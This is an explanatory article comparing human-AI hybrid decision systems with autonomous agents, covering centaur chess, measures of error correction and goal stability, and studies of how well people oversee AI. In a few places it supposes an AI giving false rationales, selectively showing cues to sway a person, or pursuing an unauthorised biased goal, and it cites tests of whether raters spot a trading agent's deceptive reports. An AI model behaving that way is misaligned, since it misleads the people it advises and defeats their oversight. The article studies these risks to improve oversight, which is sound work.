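# Human-machine hybrid decision systems and autonomous AI agents: error correction, manipulation resistance and goal stability

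## What is a hybrid decision system, and how can its alignment be compared with an autonomous agent's?

In a hybrid decision system, at least one person and one artificial intelligence (AI) each affect the final decision. An autonomous agent is an AI that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The two can differ in how well they correct errors, how easily someone can steer them by deception, and how closely they keep to the goals people gave them.

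Suppose a clinic must decide whether to approve a prescription for a patient who already takes several drugs. A doctor might decide after asking an AI about interactions and dosage. This arrangement is called a centaur, because a person leads and uses the AI as an adviser or tool. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI would read the record and draft an approval, which a pharmacist must sign or can override. A collective intelligence system is a hybrid that combines the judgements of several people and machines by voting, averaging, trading or discussion. For example, the clinic could collect separate verdicts from two doctors, a pharmacist and several models, and approve the drug if a weighted vote clears some threshold. Finally, an autonomous agent would read the record, approve the drug and send the order to the pharmacy by itself.

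A centaur and a human-in-the-loop system can look identical on a screen, but they differ in the order of events. The doctor in the centaur can form a view before asking the AI, whereas the pharmacist in the loop starts from the AI's draft. The order matters because people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this effect, known as anchoring, among the obstacles to good oversight. A pharmacist who signs every draft without reading it has no effect on the decisions, so the clinic then has an autonomous agent, even if its paperwork says a human is in the loop.

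Terminology varies. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, include systems in which a program sends each case either to the machine or to a person. In their example of melanoma screening, the model might read the skin images it can classify with high confidence and leave the rest to a dermatologist. The screening programme as a whole is a hybrid, even though only one of them judges each image. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use "centaur" more narrowly, for a model that has incorporated human intuition during training. They consider language models tuned on human feedback a step towards this, so an AI that acts entirely alone could be both a centaur in their sense and an autonomous agent in the sense given above.

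### Centaur chess

The hope that people and computers would think better together than apart dates to J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 article on "man-computer symbiosis", according to *Beyond Human and Machine* (Pareschi, 2024). Chess later supplied the name "centaur" for such a pairing, and much of the early evidence. In June 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the grandmaster Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both men consulting computers during the games. Kasparov called the format advanced chess. According to a timeline by Ozymandias (2019), a centaur player who writes under that pseudonym, the players could use a chess database or an engine (a program that analyses positions and picks moves), but not both at once. The six-game match ended 3–3, and León held further events until 2002.

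Freestyle chess dropped such limits and allowed teams of any size to use any number of engines. Eight online tournaments, the PAL/CSS series, ran from May 2005 to April 2008. Two amateurs won the first, using four engines on three computers to beat a team that included a Russian grandmaster by 2.5–1.5 in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, far below master level. Kasparov later concluded, in a remark that Saghafian and Idan quote, that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

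A four-game final is weak evidence for a rule that general, but the rest of the series mostly supported it. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) sums up the series by saying that centaurs outperformed the best humans and the best machines alone. Arno Nickel, who directed later tournaments, is more guarded in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). He remembers the answer as "yes, but...", because the machines had some spectacular successes and drew many games. An entry built around the chess computer Hydra won the second of the eight titles.

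Nickel also gives the most useful figures for the next stage, from the 2014 Freestyle Battle. Entrants could choose each round whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against automatic engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, for a lead of 53.5 to 42.5. The centaurs had the advantage of playing White more often, but correcting for that changes little. They scored about 65% with White and 45% with Black, so an even split of colours would have left them near 55%. But 20 of their 24 wins came with White, and Nickel inferred that their edge came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished without an opening advantage. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) confirms that Intagrand, a centaur team led by Anson Williams, won the title that April.

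By 2017 centaurs had lost their lead over chess engines. An engine entry, Zor, won that year's Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. Late in the event, Ozymandias calculated ratings in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* that put three centaurs within 13 points of Zor, a tiny gap when about nine games in ten were drawn. These ratings probably overstate the centaurs' strength, because Ozymandias had re-scored games decided by blunders unless one side was clearly winning anyway. Most of those blunders were mouse slips, which only players who enter moves by hand can make. After the event, Ozymandias still thought that a centaur played slightly better than an engine, but in *$20,000 ICUC* called the gap between the best of each "negligible".

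Chess has since become a common example of how such partnerships end. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that software engineering was in a "centaur phase" that might be very brief, and that in chess the machines had gone on to surpass the mixed team entirely, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. The 2017 results support a weaker claim, that engines caught up. Some evidence also suggests that human moves are still useful. Shoresh paired Leela, an engine far stronger than any person, with Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, and found high potential for the pair to outplay either member. But this result involved simulated people and a perfect or well-trained selector, whereas a real player has to know when to trust the weaker partner.

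The human contribution also changed when engines entered the competition. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players across conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. Ordinary chess strength stopped predicting results once engines were involved. Skill at working with engines did predict them, and it was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess strength. Even in the engine tournaments, people selected, tuned and governed the programs. "AI alone" therefore usually means that nobody intervened in the particular decision, though people still influenced the system that made it.

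### Alignment of a whole system

The rules of chess fix the goal for a chess engine, but in a clinic somebody has to ask what the system is for. A whole decision system is aligned if it acts on the goals its principals authorised and if people can notice and reverse its failures. Principals are the people or institutions entitled to set the goals. For the prescription, they would include the patient, the clinic and the medicines regulator.

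The definition applies to the whole system rather than to the model inside it, so a system with a flawed model can still be aligned if the pharmacist reliably stops the model's mistakes. A system can also be misaligned despite having a good model, for example if the clinic pays its staff by the number of approvals and they have learned to approve requests without checking them properly. The requirement that people can reverse failures has a counterpart in the European Union's AI Act, which, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, requires that overseers of high-risk systems can intervene in, reverse, override and disregard what the system produces.

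Three properties make this definition testable, and each needs a measure that works with or without a person present.

Error correction is the system's ability to fix wrong answers before they do harm. For a hybrid, it can be measured by counting useful corrections, in which the person is right where the AI is wrong and the person's answer prevails, and false overrides, in which the person replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one. Both counts are needed because a pharmacist who rejected every AI draft would catch all the errors but also reject every correct draft. The equivalent for an autonomous agent is the share of its own wrong first answers that its checks catch, weighed against the right answers that the same checks spoil. For errors that get past either system, a further measure is how many people later discover and can still undo, as they can with a cancelled order but often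 can't with a swallowed pill.

Manipulation resistance is how hard it is for an outside party, or the AI itself, to steer the decision with deceptive or engineered input. For example, someone might slip a forged note into the patient's record, or the AI might support a bad approval with a fluent but false rationale. A tester can run the same cases with and without the deceptive material and count how often it moves the decision the way the manipulator wanted. The effort a successful attempt takes also matters, because a trick that needs a month of preparation is less of a threat than one anyone can type.

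Goal stability means keeping to the authorised goal under pressure while accepting authorised changes to it, so a test of it has two parts. First, the tester holds the goal fixed, adds pressure such as a long queue or a bonus for speed, and counts the decisions that serve some other goal. Then someone with the authority to change the goal does so, and the tester checks whether the system follows the new one. Without the second part, a system that ignored every instruction after the first would get a perfect score. Repeating the pressure test over weeks can also reveal goal drift, a gradual, unauthorised change in the goal the system actually pursues.

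### Three baselines and automation bias

"Better" needs a comparison, and studies of hybrids use three: the person alone, the AI alone, and whichever of those two does better. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, write the difference as two formulas. If P(H) is the person's performance, P(A) the AI's and P(H+A) that of the pair, then

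- augmentation is P(H+A) − P(H), the gain over the person alone;
- complementarity, which they call synergy, is P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the gain over the better of the two.

A hybrid can do better than the human alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose a doctor working alone judges 80 of 100 prescriptions correctly, and an AI working alone judges 90 correctly. When the doctor has the final say over the AI's answers, the doctor corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but overturns 8 of its 90 correct answers. Together they get 86 right, six more than the doctor alone and four fewer than the AI alone. A study that compared only doctors with and without the AI would report a success, but it would not show whether the hybrid beat the autonomous agent.

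This pattern is also common in real experiments. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that human-AI combinations outperformed people alone on average, but not the better of the two partners. Ciancarini and Pareschi also explain why a widening gap in skill makes things worse. As the AI improves, the person has fewer mistakes left to fix and just as many correct answers to spoil, and becomes what they call an "asymmetric error channel". They apply this only to individual decisions. The same person may still add a lot by setting objectives, choosing tools or handling exceptions, which is close to what the centaur players were doing by the end.

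In the clinic example, the doctor also failed to correct six of the AI's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may have caused some of these errors. Others may be mistakes the doctor would have made unaided. To tell them apart, researchers can give comparable people the same cases, with wrong advice for some and no advice for others, and attribute the extra errors under wrong advice to the bias. The rate of agreement with the AI is a poor substitute for this test, because a pharmacist who signs 98 drafts out of 100 may be barely checking them or may be supervising a very good model.

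Automation bias can raise the pair's accuracy score. A person who accepted all of the AI's answers would bring the pair's accuracy to that of the AI alone, which in the example means a rise from 86 to 90. But the clinic would lose its only means of catching the AI's remaining mistakes, which is the usual reason for having a person there.

### What accuracy can say about goals

Most studies of hybrids score accuracy on tasks with known answers, such as whether a lesion was malignant or how a game ended. These scores are direct evidence about error correction but only indirect evidence about goals. Two systems could each get 95 prescriptions in 100 right, with one erring at random and the other always erring towards the more expensive drug. Their accuracy scores would be the same, but only the second system would give reason to suspect an unauthorised goal. Ciancarini and Pareschi make a related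 point about chess, where a strong move does not reveal the process that produced it. Even the direct evidence is patchier than the fame of centaur chess suggests, since only seven of the 84 groups of recent chess studies they mapped measured whether people and machines did better together.

Accuracy is still useful as indirect evidence. Someone who cannot tell a wrong dose from a right one is unlikely to notice that the wrong doses all favour one manufacturer. Being able to tell them apart is weaker evidence that someone would notice the bias, because spotting isolated mistakes is a different task from spotting a pattern across hundreds of decisions that each look defensible.

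Supporters of hybrids argue that people and algorithms fail in different situations. Saghafian and Idan hold that human intuition helps most when data are missing or time is short, and that a model that includes it, which they call a centaur, can beat both the best algorithm and the best experts. They cite work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients' risk of hospital readmission, in which the centaur performed best, followed by the algorithm and then the human experts.

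The case against relying on hybrids is that people struggle to oversee agents well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more steps than anyone can review, that users tire of approving them, and that long use of automation weakens the skills needed for oversight. They still want people to oversee agents, but think current designs make this steadily harder.

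## What decides whether a person and a machine correct each other's errors?

A person who can override an AI improves its decisions only if useful corrections outnumber false overrides. The doctor in the prescription example made 4 useful corrections but 8 false overrides, when 4 would have been enough to cancel the benefit. That number falls as the AI gets better, because there are fewer errors to correct.

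### The break-even rule

Let the AI be right with probability a. Let a person who has the final say be right with probability q0 when the AI is wrong, and with probability q1 when the AI is right. The person then turns a wrong answer into a right one in a share (1 − a)q0 of all cases, and a right answer into a wrong one in a share a(1 − q1). Compared with letting the AI decide, the person's net effect on accuracy is

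(1 − a)q0 − a(1 − q1).

Setting this to zero gives the break-even rate of false overrides, which is the largest share of the AI's correct answers that the person can spoil without doing net harm:

1 − q1 = q0(1 − a)/a.

Suppose a = 0.65 and q0 = 0.367. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured roughly these rates in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, when paid raters judged AI-safety tasks without seeing the AI's answers. The break-even rate is 0.367 × 0.35/0.65, or about 20%, so an overseer could wrongly reject almost one in five of the AI's correct answers before doing net harm. If a rises to 0.95 and q0 falls to 0.20 because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, the break-even rate drops to about 1%.

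Most of that drop comes from the AI's accuracy. If q0 had stayed at 0.367, the limit would still have fallen to about 2%. An AI that is right 95% of the time gives 19 correct answers for each wrong one, so an overseer improves on its accuracy only if they are more than 19 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. At 65% accuracy, a ratio of 1.9 is enough. Even an overseer who corrected every mistake of the 95% AI would lower overall accuracy by spoiling more than about 5% of its correct answers.

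People can easily overturn so many of a machine's correct answers that they do worse than the machine alone. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw the predictions of a model that was right about 90% of the time, but their own accuracy was 76%. Even if they corrected none of its mistakes, they must have overturned roughly 15% of its correct answers. Someone who corrected all of its mistakes could have overturned only about 11% before becoming less accurate than the model. Alex Moehring of Purdue University found similar behaviour among fact-checkers, who sometimes overrode an AI that put the chance of a statement being true at 95%. Moehring blamed this mainly on overconfidence in an interview with Krass for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), because the fact-checkers acted as if their own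 information was much better than it was.

Telling people to be more sceptical doesn't solve the problem, because sceptics reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates how readily a person accepts advice from how well they can tell good advice from bad. When the AI is the more accurate partner, accepting more of its advice raises accuracy, even for someone who can barely tell good advice from bad. Only better discrimination between good and bad advice raises q0 without raising the rate of false overrides.

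The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing one of the AI's mistakes did as much damage as ten false overrides, the limit for the 95% AI would rise from about 1% to about 10%. An overseer who guards against rare disasters can therefore be worth having even if they lower the system's accuracy. Studies that report only accuracy cannot show whether such an overseer is worth having.

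### Error correlation

A person can correct an AI only when the person is right and the AI is wrong. How often that happens depends on error correlation, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same cases.

A doctor and an AI might each judge 80 of 100 prescriptions correctly. If both are wrong about the same 20, neither can correct the other. If their errors never overlap, at least one of them is right every time, and a referee who always chose the correct judgment could get all 100 right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4, and the referee could get about 96 right. Each is 80% accurate in all three cases, so their individual accuracy does not show how many of each other's errors they could correct. For this reason, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals use their own cases to measure how much a model's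 errors overlap with their clinicians' errors before deploying the model.

Shi and colleagues compared the errors of human raters and AI models on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was deceiving someone and whether a robot's plan was safe. Groups of three raters, deciding by vote, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so on these tasks a person had more to add than a second model did.

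Two things limit how far this result extends. First, Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, which guaranteed that the AI would leave mistakes for people to fix. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study of other tasks, found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Second, nobody has a perfect way to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Combining human and AI judgements in the earlier study added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, and the rules that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between person and model were on average no more accurate than the better of the two.

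Choosing is harder still for someone who does not know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a person who can see how often the AI agrees with them but not how closely it tracks the truth. A scientist is often in this position, because asking a model to predict a hundred experiments is cheap and running them is not. If the AI is at least slightly informative and its errors are unrelated or opposed to the person's, the person can always give its advice some weight and be sure of gaining. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee holds only when

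γ < δ × N.

Here γ is the largest error covariance (a measure of how much two errors move together) that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance they consider possible between the AI's prediction and the truth, and N is the share of the variance in the person's own predictions that is noise. The more the two err together, the better the AI or the worse the person must be before the person can safely rely on the AI. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth would not face this restriction and could benefit from any new information in them.

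Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. The 0.96 figure probably overstates how similarly people and GPT-5 reason. ForecastBench questions resolve as yes or no, so two forecasters who both stay near 50% will miss in the same direction every time, whatever their reasons. Prompts that asked GPT-5 to think differently from people often reduced the correlation. Only the prompt for contrarian reasoning made it negative, and only on the social science experiments, where combining the human and GPT-5 forecasts still improved accuracy only slightly.

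### Information overlap and correlation neglect

One reason people and machines make the same mistakes is that they rely on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of this in February 2026. It covers a person who receives an AI's advice and combines it with what they already know, perhaps badly. They prove that

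gain from assistance = value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it.

The value is how much an ideal user with the same knowledge as the person could reduce the expected error by also learning what the AI reports. The penalty is the average gap between that ideal user's decision and the person's. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would have done better without the AI.

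Combining a person's judgment with a machine's can help a lot even when neither is much use alone. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After a single flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%.

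But suppose the AI reads the same scan as the doctor and always flags the same patients. Its flag adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would believe it was 83.1%. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it is partly based on what one already knows.

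To see how much damage this does, Amin and colleagues divide evidence into many small, equally informative cues, such as test results, past cases and bedside observations. The person and the AI each see some of the cues and average the ones they see. Information overlap, L, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The task is to estimate a number, such as how strongly a drug will affect a patient, and the loss is the expected squared error.

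The other symbols are precisions. An estimate's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a higher precision means better information. The precisions of independent sources can be added together.

- t0 is the precision of the background knowledge that the person and the AI share before either looks at the case.
- tH is the precision of the person's cues.
- tA is the precision of the AI's cues.
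- T is the sum t0 + tH + tA.

For a person who neglects correlation entirely, the losses are:

- person alone: 1/(t0 + tH)
- AI alone: 1/(t0 + tA)
- assisted person: 1/T + 2LtA/T²

The assisted person weights each source by its precision, giving a weight of tH/T to their own evidence and tA/T to the AI's. If the errors in the two sources were independent, these weights would be ideal and the loss would be 1/T. But noise in the shared cues enters the estimate twice, once through the person's own view and once through the AI's advice. This adds a term to the variance equal to twice the product of the two weights and the covariance of the errors. The covariance is L/tH, so the extra term is 2 × (tH/T) × (tA/T) × (L/tH) = 2LtA/T².

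This term combines two harms from overlap. The AI gives the person less new information, and the person counts the shared cues twice. The table separates the two by comparing the assisted person with an ideal user, for a person with t0 = 1 and tH = 4, whose loss without the AI is 1/5, or 0.200.

| Overlap L | AI's precision tA | Person alone | AI alone | Assisted person | Ideal user of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
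| 0.5 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.216 | 0.199 |

When the AI is as good as the person and half of its cues are new to the person, the pair does better than either alone (complementarity), with a loss of 0.160 compared with 0.200. Double-counting the shared cues adds almost nothing to the loss in this case.

Doubling the AI's precision to 8 improves the assisted person's result to 0.124, but the AI alone does better, at 0.111. With L = 0.5, the shared cues now have a precision of 4, which is the person's total precision. The AI therefore has all the person's information, and an ideal user would copy its estimate. The assisted person does worse by mixing in evidence that the AI has already used.

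With L = 0.9 and tA = 2, assistance raises the person's loss from 0.200 to 0.216. The AI adds so little new information that even an ideal user would reduce the loss only to 0.199. The assisted person would also be overconfident, because someone who believes the two sources are independent expects a loss of 1/T, or 0.143. For an overseer, this overconfidence may be worse than the lost accuracy, because a person who feels that the AI has confirmed a judgement has less reason to check it again.

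### What happens as the AI improves

Amin and colleagues next consider what happens when tA rises and L stays the same. They justify fixing L by imagining an AI that collects more and more cues at random from a fixed pool, and so picks up known and unknown cues in a steady proportion. They find three patterns.

- If L is below one half, the assisted person does best at first, and the AI alone later overtakes.
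- If L is between one half and a limit of 1/2 + tH/(2(t0 + tH)), a weak AI makes the person worse, a stronger one produces complementarity, and a stronger one still does better alone.
- If L is above that limit, the assisted person is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI becomes more precise than the person, and the AI should decide alone after that.

In the worked example, the limit is 0.9. With L = 0.5, the AI alone performs best once tA passes about 6.2. Error correlation also rises with tA, because a better AI has more of the cues the person relies on. In this model the correlation equals L√(tA/tH), which is 0.50 at tA = 4 and 0.71 at tA = 8.

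Amin and colleagues conclude that, for any overlap above zero, the AI alone eventually outperforms a person using it unless people learn to use it better. This condition matters because an ideal user would never do worse than the AI. The researchers suggest training people to recognise repeated evidence and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

The forecast of inevitable automation also depends on the AI continuing to find cues. In the same cue model, an AI that cannot observe the patient at the bedside might run out of evidence at tA = 5. With L = 0.5, the assisted person's loss would then be 0.150 and the AI's 0.167, so the assisted person would stay ahead until somebody gave the AI access to the missing observations. The forecast therefore depends partly on which records, sensors and conversations people will open to AI systems.

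### Classification and trust

There is evidence that people do neglect correlation. Krass also asked Moehring about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI that read the same chest X-rays as they did, and treated its assessment as if it were independent of their own. But they also gave it too little weight, whereas the person in the February model gives the AI's advice the full weight that independent evidence deserves.

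*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026), from the same team, addresses this for yes-or-no decisions. It describes people by two numbers, awareness and trust. Awareness runs from 0, for someone who ignores the overlap completely, to 1, for someone who allows for it fully. Trust, written b, multiplies the weight a person gives the AI's evidence. The right weight is b = 1, and anything less is undertrust.

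For someone with no awareness, assistance does harm when L is greater than 1 − b/2 and tA is less than tH(b + 2L − 2)/b, where tH and tA measure how informative the person's and the AI's evidence is for the yes-or-no question. With L = 0.9 and full trust (b = 1), any AI with less than 80% of the person's capability makes the person's decisions worse. At b = 0.5, the threshold falls to 60%. Undertrust therefore protects people from weak AI systems that mostly repeat what they know, because it partly cancels the double-counting.

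Lower trust also wastes good advice. With L = 0.5, cutting trust from 1 to 0.5 lowers the capability at which the AI alone performs best from 1.62 times the person's to 1.41 times. An interface that raised trust without making people more aware of overlap could improve decisions with a strong AI but worsen them with a weak, redundant one. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a more targeted intervention for radiologists who might treat an AI's agreement with a wrong diagnosis as proof that it is right. The interface could show the model's uncertainty and prompt them to look for other sources.

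Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers assisted by GPT-4o got 85.1% right, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o got alone. Workers assisted by Llama got 79.5% right, too close to the 78.7% Llama got alone to show a difference.

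Workers gave the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used each worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question to pick the likelier answer whenever the two disagreed. With GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points, still just short of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the real workers. They attribute this to the workers having read Llama's responses and judged its reasoning, which the rule could not do. A model with one signal from each partner leaves out this contribution to error correction.

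ChatBench is a poor test of whether correlation neglect does harm, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the workers' level of trust, neglect would start to do harm only when overlap exceeded about 86%. The data ruled out complete neglect but could not show how aware of overlap the workers were. The difference between the two models is also evidence that overlap is not a fixed property of a field. Both models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how much overlap there is with current systems.

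### Assumptions about people, the AI and its goals

Both models treat human behaviour as fixed, but in practice it can improve or worsen. Moehring thinks radiologists learned over time how much to rely on their own readings, and feedback might also teach them how much to rely on an AI. Relying on the AI could instead erode their skill and lower tH. A person's correction rate can also change. The raters in the study by Shi and colleagues corrected fewer of the AI's errors once they had AI help. A break-even calculation based on people's unaided performance can therefore overestimate how well they will oversee the AI.

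The AI in these models is also passive, reporting an honest average of its cues without choosing which ones to show. A system trained to win approval might learn to show mainly the cues that support what the person already believes, and a persuader can exploit correlation neglect in this way.

The most important assumption for alignment is that the person and the AI share one goal and the AI's errors are random noise around the truth. Under that assumption, overlap between their evidence only makes the AI's advice less useful, and the ideal adviser has only cues that the person lacks. If the AI might be pursuing a different goal, some overlap is useful because the person can check the AI's claims against the evidence they share. A doctor who has seen none of the AI's evidence benefits most from its advice if it is honest, but is also least able to tell if it is not.

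An unauthorised goal can also reverse the ranking of the hybrid and the AI alone. Amin and colleagues do not consider this case, but their formulas extend to it. At L = 0.5 and tA = 8, the AI alone had the lower loss. Suppose its signal is now always too high by an amount b (here a bias, not trust), perhaps because it favours larger doses. If the person suspects nothing, the assisted estimate moves by 8/13 of b and the AI's own by 8/9 of b. The losses become 0.124 + 0.379b² for the hybrid and 0.111 + 0.790b² for the AI. The hybrid is more accurate once b exceeds about 0.18, roughly half the standard deviation of the noise in the AI's signal. The person reduces the effect of the bias without detecting it, by giving weight to evidence that the AI did not supply.

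## Do people who check an AI catch its mistakes?

People who check an AI catch some of its mistakes, but when the AI is the better judge, they usually change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In several experiments, they also caught fewer mistakes after seeing the AI's suggestions than they would have without them. This loss is easy to miss because overall accuracy can stay almost the same.

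### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the arrangement the break-even rule describes.

The experiments scored performance on different scales, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, M1 and M2, divided by the pooled standard deviation s of the individual scores:

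g = J × (M1 − M2)/s, where J ≈ 1 − 3/(4n − 9).

Here n is the total number of participants, and J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 would mean a gap of about 5 points.

Hybrids outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better partner (g = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Hybrids did better than either partner when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI alone outperformed people (g = −0.54).

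Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks run by one research team. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and people with the AI got 69%, less than the 73% they would have got by accepting all of its answers. On bird images, people alone got 81% right and people with the AI got 90%.

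The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the break-even ratio was the same. To do better than the AI alone, people had to be about 2.7 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 images. In the review task, they spoiled four more answers per 100 than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, but they did not test this.

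Results varied widely, and nearly all of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or trading desk. Because the effect sizes measure net performance, we can't tell from them whether a pair fell short because people missed the AI's errors or because they overruled its correct answers. The AI systems are also old, since few of the experiments used generative AI.

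*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, addresses the last problem. It used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by late October 2026. Hybrids again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes included the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person was improving on the AI. The uncertainty ranges for the earlier −0.23 and the newer −0.35 overlap, so the newer figure is not evidence that hybrids have become worse.

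### Oversight of AI on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues directly counted useful corrections on tasks much closer to AI oversight. In the summer of 2026 they recruited 416 raters through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. On some questions, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously during a long job. The rest included questions about factual research, cultural knowledge and which of two replies a user had preferred.

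Without help, committees of three were slightly less accurate than Sonnet. But their mistakes only partly overlapped, so an ideal selector that took the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

People often corrected the kind of mistake an overseer is there to catch. Among robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe ones that people accepted. People were also sometimes too cautious, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted. On reports by a trading agent that had received insider tips, people were less suspicious than Sonnet. They cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had flagged as deceptive, but missed four deceptive ones that it caught.

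A second AI would have been a less useful checker than a person. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall. This fits the finding that the two models' errors were more closely correlated with each other than with people's.

Shi and colleagues then gave raters two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose among them. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence in them to discourage raters from defaulting to its top answer. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest for the rater. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

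| Help given | Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Showing raters candidate answers barely changed overall accuracy because it reduced both useful corrections of Sonnet, from 12.7% of all questions to about 7%, and false overrides, from 15.5% to about 11%. The raters' answers had become more like Sonnet's, so an ideal selector choosing between Sonnet and the assisted committee would have scored about 72%, six points less than with the unaided committee.

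The subtask results show that an accuracy score can be misleading. On the questions that the researchers held back for testing, committees working on subtasks scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone and 64.6% for unaided people. This meets the usual definition of complementarity, and those three numbers alone would seem to justify recommending the method. But across all the questions, committees using it corrected about two-fifths fewer of Gemini's errors than unaided committees did. Their score rose because they replaced fewer of Gemini's correct answers with wrong ones.

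This can be a bad trade for an overseer. On detailed plans that a robot should have refused, the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. They also approved more safe plans, so their accuracy would have risen on a test made up mostly of safe plans.

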